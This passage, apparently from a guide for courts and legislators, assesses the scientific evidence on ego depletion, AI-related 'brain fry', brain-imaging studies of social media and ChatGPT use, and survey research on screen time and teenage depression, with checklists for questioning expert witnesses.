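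The new experiment is probably the best evidence for the theory, but it may be evidence for something less surprising. In a remark that a reader quotes beneath Baumeister's essay, Inzlicht says that the experiment induced depletion much as researchers normally induce fatigue. Few people doubt that long, hard mental work makes people perform worse, and Hagger and Chatzisarantis said in 2016 that they believed in depletion in that sense. The theory became famous for a bolder claim, that a few minutes of restraint weaken self-control in unrelated tasks, and the two largest replications suggest that this effect is tiny or absent. A drop in performance after tiring work also would not show that a resource had run low, since bored or unmotivated people do worse too.

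Researchers still use the theory. *Illegitimate tasks and quiet quitting* (2026) treats depletion as an established reason why employees given unreasonable tasks stop making an effort. An expert witness could cite that article as recent support for depletion, and a judge would have to notice that the article had assumed the theory.

### A checklist for mechanism claims

A judge or legislator can put four questions to anyone who offers a mechanism:

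1. Has a preregistered replication found the effect? The study must also be large enough. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.1, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group. (Small samples cause similar trouble in brain imaging.)
2. Did a manipulation check show that the exposure produced the supposed inner state? Researchers have to measure that state separately from the harm. If a chatbot's agreement is supposed to cause delusions by removing doubt, they should measure doubt as well as delusions.
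3. What result would prove the claim wrong? The claimant should answer before seeing the data and should not be free to explain away a failure afterwards.
4. Has anyone linked the mechanism to the harm itself? Giving up early on an impossible puzzle is a long way from relapsing into drug use or breaking a diet. Even now, few studies directly connect decision fatigue with what people eat in real life, according to *The Effect of Decision Fatigue on Food Choices* (2025).

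The fourth question matters most to a court because a real mechanism may have played no part in the plaintiff's injury. A mechanism that fails the checklist should add no weight to the plaintiff's direct evidence of harm.

### Does AI use exhaust the mind?

A current claim about AI resembles ego depletion. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. The team, from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers. Of those who used AI, 14 percent said they had experienced brain fry (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more fatigue and 19 percent more overload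 (Fortune, 2026).

The survey fails the first question on the checklist. It is a single study of 1,488 American workers, and Warsaw Business Journal's *AI creating cognitive overload as workload increases* (2026) was still relying on it nine months later. Bedard and colleagues themselves say that some earlier studies link AI use to less exhaustion and others to more, sometimes in the same populations.

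The researchers also did not manipulate any variables. Employees who oversee several AI agents may have harder jobs or longer hours, and the Warsaw article suggests a simpler cause, that employers expect more work from people who have AI. The 14 percent figure also depends on respondents judging for themselves whether AI had tired them, and someone worn out by a deadline may not be able to tell.

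The phrase "beyond one's cognitive capacity" also makes the claim hard to refute. Unless researchers measure capacity in advance, they can explain any result by saying that exhausted workers exceeded their capacity and alert workers did not. Bedard and colleagues did find that people who used AI to replace routine tasks had lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue. This narrows the claim, since the problem cannot simply be AI use in general.

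A rival theory's prediction could conflict with this result. *AI promises to free workers from grunt work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes psychologists who warn that people need dull tasks to recover, and that AI could drain them by taking those tasks away. If so, workers who hand over their routine tasks should become more tired. An expert who cited both theories could explain fatigue in almost any worker with an AI tool.

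The evidence of harm is also weak. Bedard's team reports more errors, more decision fatigue and a stronger intention to quit, but these are workers' own accounts. A survey of feelings can establish that people feel exhausted, but not that they think badly as a result. In Vohs's experiment, people who had felt great strain did no worse afterwards. Boston Consulting Group is suitably cautious in its own summary, writing that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

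An experiment could separate these possibilities. In *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*, Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019) had people do a well-practised attention task before and after an hour of either a demanding Stroop task or a similar but easier one. Researchers could replace the Stroop task with three hours of office work, randomly assigning some employees to check an AI agent's output and others to do the same work themselves. If the first group reported more fatigue and made more errors on the attention task, the result would support the claim. The researchers should then test everyone again the next morning, because tiredness that is gone after a night's sleep is an ordinary result of work and would not support Florida's allegation that users have lost their critical thinking skills.

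## Judging brain-imaging evidence

Brain imaging can help check how a chatbot or a social media app might cause harm, but it is less direct than it looks. Researchers have to run a long statistical analysis before they can draw any image of brain activity, and a difference between two groups' brains is not in itself an injury.

### From signal to published claim

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain. Fresh blood flows to brain cells after they become active, so the signal peaks a few seconds after the activity. fMRI does not measure dopamine. Structural MRI uses the same scanner to measure anatomy, such as the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's cell bodies. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp that arise when large groups of cells fire together. EEG can time activity to within milliseconds but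 locates it poorly, especially in deep structures such as the hippocampus, which helps form memories.

*Association of Habitual Checking Behaviors on Social Media* (Maza, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the usual steps from an fMRI signal to a claim. The researchers scanned adolescents who were waiting to see a happy, angry or blurred face. For each voxel, a tiny cube of brain, they estimated how much the signal rose after a cue for a happy or angry face and subtracted the rise after a neutral cue. They adjusted these estimates for head movement and tested every voxel for a link with social media use. To limit false positives, they kept only clusters of at least 80 voxels that had each passed a strict threshold (p < 0.001). They used earlier research on those regions to interpret the result.

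The coloured patches in a brain-activity image mark where a statistical test passed the threshold, so an uncoloured region may have been just as active.

### How the inference fails

Reverse inference means concluding that a mental state is present because a brain region associated with it is active. The conclusion is weak if the region is also active in many other states. Suppose 20 of 100 people have a craving, and a region is active in 80 percent of them and 40 percent of the rest. The region is then active in 16 people who have a craving and 32 who don't, so someone whose region is active has only a 33 percent chance of having a craving.

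Brain-imaging research on "likes" is easy to misread as evidence of addiction. *The Developing Brain in the Digital Era*, a review, describes an experiment in which researchers showed 34 adolescents Instagram photos with made-up numbers of likes. *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain*, a policy article, reports that likes in such experiments were associated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, and discusses this finding as part of an account of addiction. But reward regions are also active during ordinary pleasures, a problem that also weakens the dopamine theory.

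Flexible analysis is a separate problem. Researchers choose how to correct for movement, which regions or brain rhythms to examine and where to set the threshold, and they may settle on the choices that produce a result. They also run many tests. If a team tests 1,000 connections between brain areas and none truly differs between the groups, about 50 will still be significant at the 5 percent level. Statistical corrections can remove most of these false positives, but they don't correct exaggerated estimates of the effects that remain. Maza's team, for example, selected the clusters that passed the threshold and then estimated the effects in those same clusters. This tends to make effects look larger than they are, as happened with ego depletion when only the successful experiments were published.

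Small samples make the exaggeration worse. Marek and colleagues (2022) argued in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* that correlations between brain measures and behaviour are usually too weak for small studies to detect reliably. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Researchers need about 780 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1, and about 3,100 for a true correlation of 0.05. In a study of 25 people, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so any significant result would overstate a true correlation of 0.1 at least fourfold.

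Many brain-imaging studies of social media are small. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* found 13 studies that had scanned people during a task, but the tasks varied too much to compare the results directly. One of these studies compared 12 people with a social networking addiction and 13 with a gaming addiction to 23 healthy people. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they reacted to emotional words.

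Not all imaging studies need thousands of people. Researchers who compare the same person's responses to two kinds of picture can use far smaller samples, because each person serves as their own comparison. But a claim that heavy users' brains differ from light users' brains is about differences between people, so it does need the larger sample.

### Habitual checking and the adolescent brain

Maza's study is one of the better ones because it followed the same children for three years. The team recruited 178 pupils from three middle schools in rural North Carolina and analysed data from 169, who were about 13 on average at the start. In the first year, the children reported how often they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. The team classed the 56 who checked more than 15 times a day in total as habitual checkers. The 79 "nonhabitual" children checked each platform less than once a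 day, so comparing these two groups was close to comparing heavy users with non-users.

Once a year, the children played a game in the scanner. A cue showed them what kind of face was at stake, and they had to press a button quickly when a target appeared. A fast press earned a happy face in some rounds and avoided an angry one in others. The game did not include social media.

At age 12, the habitual checkers showed weaker responses to the cues than the nonhabitual children in several brain regions, including the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and the ventral striatum. Their responses then grew each year, while the nonhabitual children's shrank. Maza and colleagues concluded that habitual checking "may be" associated with changes in the brain's sensitivity to social rewards and punishments.

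The groups already differed at the first scan, so the study cannot show whether frequent checking altered the children's brains or whether children whose brains were developing differently were more drawn to their phones. Maza's team acknowledged this. They asked about checking only once, so they also could not tell whether a child's brain responses changed when the child's habits did.

The meaning of the brain responses is also unclear. The pattern did not differ detectably between happy and angry faces, so it is hard to describe as a change in reward alone. The team also discussed two rival theories of reward-seeking. In one, strong reward responses drive teenagers to seek more rewards, and in the other, weak responses drive them to make up the deficit. The habitual checkers had weak responses at 12 and stronger ones later, so an expert could cite the responses at either age as evidence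 of a compulsion.

The study did not test whether the growing brain responses were followed by depression, lost sleep or worse grades. Maza's team wrote that the change might help some teenagers navigate a digital world. The Winston Center, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, describes the greater sensitivity as "not necessarily good or bad" in its summary of the study, *The brains of teens who frequently check social media become increasingly sensitive*.

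Larger studies offer little evidence that screens generally affect brain development. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study repeatedly scans thousands of American children. Miller and colleagues (2023) used its data to compare children's reported screen use with how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together at rest. They found no meaningful relationship and no sign that screen use changed how these patterns matured over two years. *Navigating the Algorithm*, a review of social media and adolescent mental health, contrasts Maza's result with studies that found no effect of screen use on the brain's functional organisation.

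These findings do not refute Maza's, because the ABCD children were younger, were resting in the scanner, and were measured on total screen use, which includes films and homework. A lawyer could not use the ABCD findings to prove that habitual checking is harmless, but they make it harder to claim that heavy screen use visibly rewires most children's brains.

### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known brain study of chatbots, has an important advantage over Maza's because the researchers decided who used the product. They randomly assigned 54 people from five Boston-area universities to three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another could use websites but no AI, and the third had no tools. Everyone wrote three essays in separate sessions while wearing a 32-electrode headset.

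The team estimated connectivity, meaning how strongly the signal at one electrode predicted the signal at another. Connectivity was generally strongest in people who wrote unaided and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had more trouble quoting from them minutes later. The team called the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt."

Random assignment makes it plausible that the tools caused these differences. But the differences arose while people were using the tools, so they don't show a lasting loss of skill. The groups also moved their hands and eyes differently, and Kosmyna's team suggested that scrolling might explain some of the search group's brain activity.

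The fourth session came closer to testing for a lasting effect. Participants who had previously used ChatGPT wrote without tools, and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The session was optional and depended on availability, and only 18 of the 54 participants took part, so random assignment no longer fully protected against differences between these smaller groups.

In the alpha and beta frequency bands, the former ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity than the unaided group had in its second and third sessions, but stronger connectivity than that group had in its first. One would expect roughly this result from people writing their first unaided essay of the study, whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them. They were also writing about a topic they had already covered, which may have required less thought. The team had not recorded their brain activity during unaided writing before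 the study began.

The essays don't show an obvious loss either. Human teachers and an AI judge gave high scores to the essays that the former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, although these essays were less distinctive and reused some phrases typical of the ChatGPT group.

Kosmyna's team also interpreted similar signals in different ways. They suggested that connectivity fell among people who kept using ChatGPT because the brain had become more efficient with practice, but they called low connectivity among people who had stopped using it "under-engagement." Either interpretation might be right, but connectivity alone is not enough to tell. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that the brains of ChatGPT users were "less engaged," but included scientists' warnings against reading too much into the experiment.

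Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, pointed out that weaker connectivity might instead reflect a change of strategy, shifting attention or lower motivation. They calculated that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The usual target is 80 percent, but with 18 people per group, a single comparison reaches even that only if the difference is nearly a full standard deviation or larger.

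Stanković and colleagues' most serious criticism is that Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 analyses on pairs of electrodes without explaining how they chose them or whether they had corrected all the results for the number of tests. In the theta band, a slow rhythm, Kosmyna's team reported 26 significant differences between the search and unaided groups. If they had tested 1,000 pairs without correction, chance alone would have produced about 50. In the study's favour, 22 of the 26 connections were stronger in the unaided group, whereas chance differences should fall in both directions. But nearby electrodes pick up overlapping signals, so chance differences can also fall in the same direction.

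Stanković's team also found contradictory statements in the preprint about whether the former or the new ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately in the last session. In the first session, people who used a search engine quoted about as well as those who wrote unaided, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on any outside tool builds up cognitive debt.

Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, had already asked journalists not to describe their study with words such as "harm," "damage" and "brain rot," and said that peer review had only just begun. But their preprint had described "a likely decrease in learning skills." The project's web page, also titled *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, is more cautious and calls for research into "any potential changes in learning skills."

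Other researchers have been less careful. In November 2026, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, described cognitive debt as an erosion of recall and comprehension that "accumulates" and had been "demonstrated experimentally." Two months earlier, *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on AI use, had still described the Boston experiment as a preprint with 54 participants. An expert who cites the programming paper as further support for cognitive debt may be counting that experiment twice.

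### Telzer and Goldfield in the Los Angeles litigation

Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist at the University of North Carolina and a co-author of Maza's study, is one of the plaintiffs' experts in the social media cases before the Los Angeles County Superior Court. In her report to the court, she wrote that studies over time "prove that heavy social media use results in functional and structural changes" in the teenage brain. The companies argued that this contradicted what she had told the New York Times about Maza's study: "We can't make causal claims that social media is changing the brain."

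Judge Kuhl allowed Telzer to testify, noting that the remark came from a newspaper interview, not a peer-reviewed article, and appeared to concern only Maza's study. Telzer could reasonably reach a firmer conclusion from many studies together, and the companies could raise the apparent contradiction in cross-examination.

The judge's point about the interview is weak because Maza's peer-reviewed article contains the same caution. The judge's other point is stronger and follows the approach of *Garner*, the diesel exhaust case.

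Combining studies does not remove a weakness they all share. If ten studies all compare children who chose to check their phones often with children who did not, combining them reduces the role of chance but leaves open whether the two groups already differed. Telzer testified that newer research, including experiments, had changed the picture since 2023. In the quoted testimony, however, she concluded from this research that social media is causally linked to depression. The research could support that opinion without supporting her opinion about the brain.

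Some of Telzer's own research also suggests that brain differences can come first. Her report cites a 2024 study she co-wrote, which found that early "neural vulnerabilities" predicted addiction-like social media use and depressive symptoms over five years. Causation could run in both directions, but the finding gives the companies a plausible alternative explanation for Maza's results. Judge Kuhl was probably right to admit Telzer's testimony, but jurors would have good reason to discount the claim about brain changes unless Telzer could identify studies that ruled out this explanation.

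Gary Goldfield, another of the plaintiffs' experts, was more open about the limits of the imaging research. He wrote that it was "still in its infancy" and that he had not seen an imaging study with benign results. He acknowledged that some might exist and that publication bias might have kept others unpublished. He still concluded that the evidence "converges" on a biological explanation for excessive use. His admission undermines that conclusion, because publication bias could make the published studies agree.

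Goldfield also misdescribed Maza's study. He listed it among "experimental" studies, although nobody assigned the children to check their phones. He wrote that the task involved likes and positive comments, when it involved faces. He also presented the growing response in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control, as evidence that social media harms the brain, but Maza's team suggested only that the growing response might mean self-control took more effort.

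Judge Kuhl quoted Goldfield's discussion of the imaging research at length but did not assess it separately. She considered the companies' broader objections, including that he had grouped many harms together and relied on studies with known limitations, and held that the limitations of some studies did not make his whole review unreliable. This is a reasonable way to treat a review covering many kinds of evidence, but it means we can infer little about the quality of the brain research from her decision to admit his testimony. The companies' lawyers could expose his errors about Maza's study in cross-examination if they have read its methods section.

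### Questions for an imaging expert

A judge, lawyer or legislator does not need to understand the physics of a scanner to test this kind of evidence. Several questions require only plain answers:

1. What were people doing during the recording, and how closely did it resemble using the product?
2. Did the researchers assign people to use the product, or at least measure their brains before they started?
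3. How many tests did the researchers run, which ones did they plan in advance, and how did they correct for the rest?
4. How large a difference could a study of this size reliably detect?
5. What else produces the same brain response, and would the expert have called the opposite result harmful too?

Above all, a brain difference should predict a harm that people can observe without a scanner. To test this, researchers could scan teenagers at 13 and check their school attendance, sleep and psychiatric diagnoses at 15. They should then see whether the scans improve on predictions from a simple questionnaire about mood and phone use at 13. For chatbots, they could record students' brain activity while they write with AI and see whether it predicts how well they write without AI a term later. If the brain measure adds nothing to the prediction, a court can decide the case on the attendance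 records, diagnoses and essays.

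## Judging survey evidence: the dispute over screen time

Psychologists have argued for years about whether screens harm teenagers, often using the same surveys. One camp reports that technology use accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in teenagers' well-being, while the other reports that heavy users are much more likely to be depressed. Both can be true of the same data, so a judge or legislator needs to know how to convert one kind of result into the other. Surveys of chatbot users will raise the same problem.

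### Thousands of analyses instead of one

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski started the main dispute in 2019 with a study that Orben also presents in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis. They were concerned about how much freedom large surveys give researchers. The Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born around 2000, asked teenagers 24 questions about their well-being and asked their parents another 25. A researcher can average any of these answers, compare the average with hours of television, gaming or social media, and choose whether to adjust for family background. As with brain scans, the researcher can then publish only the most striking result. The size of the surveys adds to the problem, because with 62,000 respondents a correlation of only 0.008 is statistically significant.

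Orben and Przybylski's remedy was specification curve analysis, in which researchers list the defensible ways of analysing the data, run them all and order the results from most negative to most positive. They applied it to two American surveys and one British survey, covering 355,358 adolescents in total. They identified 372 analyses for the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, 40,966 for Monitoring the Future and about 604 million for the British survey. They ran 20,004 of the British analyses. Even the 604 million did not cover every possible analysis, because each used either a fixed set of control variables or none.

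On a scale from −1 to 1, the median association between technology use and well-being was −0.035 and −0.005 in the American surveys and −0.032 in the British one. Technology use explained at most about 0.4 percent of the variance in well-being. Predicting each teenager's score from their technology use, instead of guessing the average for everyone, would therefore reduce the squared errors by no more than that. Orben and Przybylski concluded that such effects were probably too small to justify a change in policy.

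They also compared technology with other parts of teenagers' lives. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being as technology use did. In the British data, wearing glasses had a more negative association than technology use. But technology use in the British data also had about the same association with low well-being as binge drinking or having been arrested, which could support an alarming headline. The correlation for glasses is unlikely to reflect how much glasses themselves lower well-being, and the comparison with binge drinking deserves equal caution.

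"At most 0.4 percent" refers to the highest of the three surveys' medians, not the largest result from any single analysis. When Orben and Przybylski looked at social media alone in the British data, the median was 0.9 percent. Variance explained also doesn't depend on direction, so analyses in which technology users were happier contribute to it. This helps explain why squaring the median British association of −0.032 gives only 0.1 percent.

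The method is still useful for checking an expert's choices. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who later became an expert for the plaintiffs in the Los Angeles social media cases, published an influential analysis of Monitoring the Future in 2017. Her team combined questions from different scales into its own measure of well-being. Orben and Przybylski calculated that, without control variables, this choice produced a more negative result for social media than about 88 percent of the alternatives. Twenge's team may have had good reasons for it, but a lawyer should ask how the result changes under other choices.

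### Where the critics were right

In *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that Orben and Przybylski had averaged the wrong exposures, obscured the results for girls and heavy users, and relied on a statistic that understates risk.

The complaint about exposure is correct. Twenge explains in *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* that television has a weaker association with well-being than digital media do, so including it weakens the measured association. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the median association was −0.071 for electronic devices and −0.012 for television. An average that includes television helps neither side in a lawsuit that blames Instagram for harm.

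*Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being* (Semken and Rossell, 2022) reanalysed two of the surveys and reported results separately for each technology and outcome. The odds of suicidal thoughts were 1.88 times as high among teenagers who used devices for at least five hours a day as among those who did not use them. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. If 10 percent of non-users had such thoughts, an odds ratio of 1.88 would imply about 17 percent of the heaviest users did, a relative risk of 1.7. Most teenagers fall between these two extremes of use.

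The association between social media use and poor mental health seems stronger for girls than for boys. Semken and Rossell found that the difference in depression scores between the heaviest social media users and non-users was about 1.1 points larger for girls, on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference between the sexes was not statistically significant when they reduced the scores to yes or no, perhaps because this discards information. In 2022, critics reran the specification curves for social media alone and for girls alone. The median associations for girls were between −0.11 and −0.24, equivalent to about 1 to 6 percent of the variance.

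A straight line fitted to survey data can miss differences between heavy users and everyone else. Twenge notes that non-users are often slightly worse off than people who use digital media for about an hour a day, and that well-being then declines as use rises. A straight line through all of that data may be almost flat. But researchers can also exaggerate the harm by comparing heavy users only with the happiest group. According to HealthDay's *Moderate social media use tied to the best well-being outcomes in teens* (2026), Ben Singh and colleagues studied 100,991 students and found that girls in grades 7 to 9 with the highest use had 3.13 times the odds of low well-being compared with moderate users, who had the best outcomes.

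The dispute over control variables is harder to resolve. In the British data, the median association was −0.068 without controls and −0.005 with them, so almost the whole result depends on whether controls are included. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) uses simulations to show how researchers who ignore social and psychological influences can reach biased conclusions. Twenge objects that some of the usual controls, such as physical activity and attitudes towards school, may be part of how screens cause harm. If a phone keeps a boy from exercising and he becomes depressed as a result, adjusting for exercise hides part of the phone's effect.

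Each side is right about some of the control variables. Phone use cannot affect a mother's ethnicity, so researchers can safely adjust for ethnicity. A child's closeness to their parents could be a cause of heavy phone use or a result of it, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which. Researchers would need to measure closeness before the heavy use began. The analyses with controls also covered about 6,600 families instead of 11,000, because many had not answered every question. Some of the drop in the association after adding controls may therefore be due to differences between the families who remained and those left out.

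Semken and Rossell add that a specification curve gives analyses that omit an important control the same weight as those that include it. In their simulation of a harmless exposure, this equal weighting produced a false alarm every time. It could therefore have made technology look more harmful in the 2019 study, even though averaging different technologies had the opposite effect.

### Converting 0.4 percent into cases of depression

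The critics' last complaint, that variance explained understates risk, is a matter of arithmetic. The square root of 0.004 is about 0.063, which is the correlation. Now suppose that half of adolescents are heavy users and that 10 percent of all adolescents are depressed. For two yes-or-no variables, with *p* the share of heavy users and *q* the share of depressed adolescents:

> correlation = difference in depression rates × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ √(*q*(1 − *q*))

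The two square roots are 0.5 and 0.3, so the difference in rates is 0.063 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or about 3.8 percentage points. Since the groups are equal in size and the overall rate is 10 percent, about 11.9 percent of heavy users and 8.1 percent of the others are depressed, a relative risk of about 1.47. If heavy use causes the whole difference, it produces about 38,000 extra cases of depression per million heavy users.

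That result depends on several assumptions besides causation. The calculation treats a correlation between scores as if it were a correlation between yes-or-no categories. If use and depression instead follow bell curves, and researchers label the top half of users "heavy" and the most depressed tenth "depressed," the relative risk falls to about 1.2. The calculation also assumes that the association for general well-being applies to depression, and that all of it points towards harm. The table shows how much the result changes under different assumptions.

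| Assumption | Heavy users depressed | Others depressed | Relative risk | Extra cases per million heavy users, if causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% of variance, yes-or-no categories | 11.9% | 8.1% | 1.47 | 38,000 |
| The same, but from bell-curve scores | 10.9% | 9.1% | 1.19 | 18,000 |
| The same as the first row, but only a tenth of adolescents are heavy users | 15.7% | 9.4% | 1.68 | 63,000 |
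| 0.1% of variance, as in the British data with controls | 10.9% | 9.1% | 1.21 | 19,000 |
| 0.9% of variance, as for social media alone in the British data | 12.8% | 7.2% | 1.80 | 57,000 |

The same number looks negligible to someone trying to predict what will happen to one child. In the first row, 88 percent of heavy users are not depressed, so a parent who knows only that a daughter is a heavy user knows little about her risk. If heavy use causes some cases of depression and prevents none, about two thirds of the depressed heavy users would have been depressed anyway, which matters when one of them sues. On the same assumption, a health minister responsible for a million heavy users has 38,000 additional patients. In *Associations between screen time and lower psychological well-being among children and adolescents*, Twenge and her colleague W. Keith Campbell reported relative risks for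 outcomes such as a diagnosis of depression, a kind of statistic that suits the minister's purpose.

Variance explained is a particularly poor guide when the harm is uncommon. If heavy use doubled the risk of depression, from 6.7 to 13.3 percent, it would still explain only about 1.2 percent of the variance. Orben and Przybylski were therefore wrong to draw a conclusion about policy so quickly from a small percentage. But converting the percentage into cases does not show that screens caused them, since the same conversion could be applied to the correlation between eating potatoes and lower well-being.

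Haidt, a social psychologist, argues on his blog After Babel that even these figures may be too low. If social media changes how a whole class spends its time, a girl without an account may also suffer, because her friends are all online. Comparing her with them would then understate the harm. This is plausible, but researchers cannot test it with surveys of individuals. They would need to compare whole schools or regions that adopted social media at different times.

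### Reported hours and recorded hours

Most of these figures rely on teenagers' own estimates of their use. *Adolescents' online communication and well-being* cites work by Parry and colleagues, who concluded that such estimates are not a valid substitute for objective measures.

Random mistakes in reported screen time make a real association look weaker. If teenagers' estimates have a correlation of 0.4 with their actual hours, and their mistakes are unrelated to mood, a true correlation of 0.16 between screen time and mood would appear in the survey as about 0.06. The share of variance explained would fall from 2.6 percent to 0.4 percent.

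Mistakes in reporting screen time can create an association where none exists if they depend on mood. A depressed boy, for example, may remember spending an entire bad week on his phone when he did not. This might be why the median association in the British data was −0.046 when teenagers rated their own well-being and almost zero when their parents rated it.

But parents may not know how their children feel. Semken and Rossell found that teenagers who used social media for at least seven hours a day had 2.72 times non-users' odds of reporting depressive symptoms, while their parents' odds of reporting serious difficulties were about half those of non-users' parents. The parents' questionnaire asked about fighting, fidgeting and temper as well as unhappiness, and a sad child who stays in her bedroom with a phone may cause her parents little trouble.

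Recorded data do not consistently favour one side. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) pooled 153 studies that followed children over time. The link between social media use and poorer positive development was stronger when devices recorded the use, but the link between social media use and depression was weaker when clinicians or research staff assessed the symptoms.

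Courts should have better data on chatbot use because companies store conversations. Jacob Irwin's lawyers, for example, could count his messages instead of relying on his memory. An expert who bases an opinion about chatbots on estimated hours should explain why no logs were available.

### Which came first

Unhappy teenagers may spend more time online because they are unhappy, an explanation the psychologist Candice Odgers favours. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published on After Babel, contrasts this with Haidt's view that social pressure and addictive design draw teenagers into heavy use and then into depression. Both explanations could be true, for different teenagers or for the same one at different times.

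Following children for longer should help separate the two explanations. Teague's team found a correlation of 0.09 between social media use and depression in such studies, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.12. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, that is a relative risk of about 1.7. The team claims too much when it says that its results demonstrate temporal ordering, meaning that the use came before the depression. Only about 21 percent of the results were adjusted for how the children were doing at the start. Without that adjustment, a girl who was depressed in both surveys would count as evidence that her use came first.

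The correlation was 0.12 in studies lasting up to a year, 0.04 in those lasting one to three years and 0.03 in longer ones. The effects of social media may fade, but reverse causation would produce the same pattern, because a depressed teenager is more likely to still be depressed after six months than after four years.

Several recent studies have found little effect from one year to the next. *Cross-sectional and longitudinal associations of screen time with adolescent depression and anxiety* (2025) reports weak links over time and concludes that high screen time is unlikely to cause either condition. Cheng and Humphrey (2026) reached a similar conclusion from their research in Manchester, described in *New large study finds little evidence that social media and gaming cause psychological problems in teenagers*. They did not rule out short-term harm, and annual surveys are poorly suited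 to detecting effects that last only a few hours.

Other studies do find later harm. Imperial College London's *Children’s extended social media use linked to increased depression and anxiety* reports this link in a large British cohort. Mireille Toledano, a professor who worked on the study, still says there is not enough evidence that social media use "by itself" is harmful. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on social media and mental health* reports no significant link between two or more hours of daily use at 14 and mental health problems or self-harm at 17, but it links heavy use to an increase of "about three per cent" in suicide attempts. Legislators should ask whether such an increase is relative or in percentage points. If 70 in every 1,000 teenagers would have attempted suicide anyway, a relative increase of 3 percent adds about 2 attempts, while an increase of 3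 percentage points adds 30.

Judges may have to let experts on both sides interpret the studies that found no association. The Los Angeles County Superior Court, in its ruling on experts in the social media cases, quoted the *Garner* decision, which held that reasonable scientists can disagree about whether the lack of an association is "exonerative" or "merely inconclusive." The disagreement narrows if each expert says how large an effect the study could have missed. For example, a typical British analysis with controls found an association of −0.005, with a margin of error of about 0.02 either way. If the controls were the right ones, that analysis rules out an association as strong as −0.05 but not one of −0.02.

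The newer research makes it unlikely that ordinary screen time causes much lasting depression in the average teenager. This conclusion is less certain for social media specifically, for girls in early adolescence, and for the heaviest users. Experiments avoid the problem of whether social media use or depression came first. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) found a small average benefit from cutting back, but only in students and adults.

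It is also unclear whether technology is becoming more harmful. *There Is No Evidence That Associations Between Adolescents' Digital Technology Engagement...* reports mixed results from three nationally representative samples. Over about a decade, the link between technology and depression weakened, while the link between social media and emotional problems strengthened.

### The same teenager on different days

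Within-person studies compare a teenager's mood on days of heavy and light screen use. Family income and temperament barely change from day to day, so they cannot explain the difference. A quarrel with a friend still could, since it might both lower the teenager's mood and lead her to use her phone more.

*Diverse platforms, diverse effects* analyses 44,211 daily diaries that 479 Dutch adolescents kept over 100 days. Participants consulted their phones' screen-time records, which avoided much of the guesswork in ordinary surveys. The researchers classed 60 percent of the adolescents as experiencing consistently negative effects on well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends, and 13.6 percent as experiencing both harm and benefit.

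An earlier study, *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), had different results. Researchers repeatedly asked teenagers over one week how happy they felt. After passive use, such as scrolling, 46 percent tended to feel better, 10 percent felt worse and 44 percent felt no different, according to *Dynamics of adolescents’ smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral*. The two teams measured different things over different periods, so they could both be right, but an expert who quotes only one of these percentages hides a serious disagreement.

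Vuorre and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of headcount altogether, and they may be right, because chance alone can produce large counts. Suppose that social media affects nobody, and that researchers estimate a separate correlation for each teenager from 92 days of diaries. If they count every estimate below −0.05 as harm and every estimate above 0.05 as benefit, about 32 percent of teenagers will look harmed and another 32 percent will look helped. Better statistical models reduce this error by pulling extreme estimates towards the average. Chance is unlikely to account for all of the Dutch 60 percent, but the figure is still not a count of injured teenagers, because chance may account for part of it and because feeling slightly less happy one evening is much less serious than depression.

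How teenagers respond to what they see may matter more than how long they spend online. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use predicts...* (2026) states in its title that young adolescents' emotional reactions to comparing themselves with people who seem better off, rather than their social media use, predict a rise in symptoms of depression. Jacqueline Nesi, a psychologist quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), thinks a small number of people use social media so compulsively that "addiction" may be the right word, but that it is the wrong word for the vast majority.

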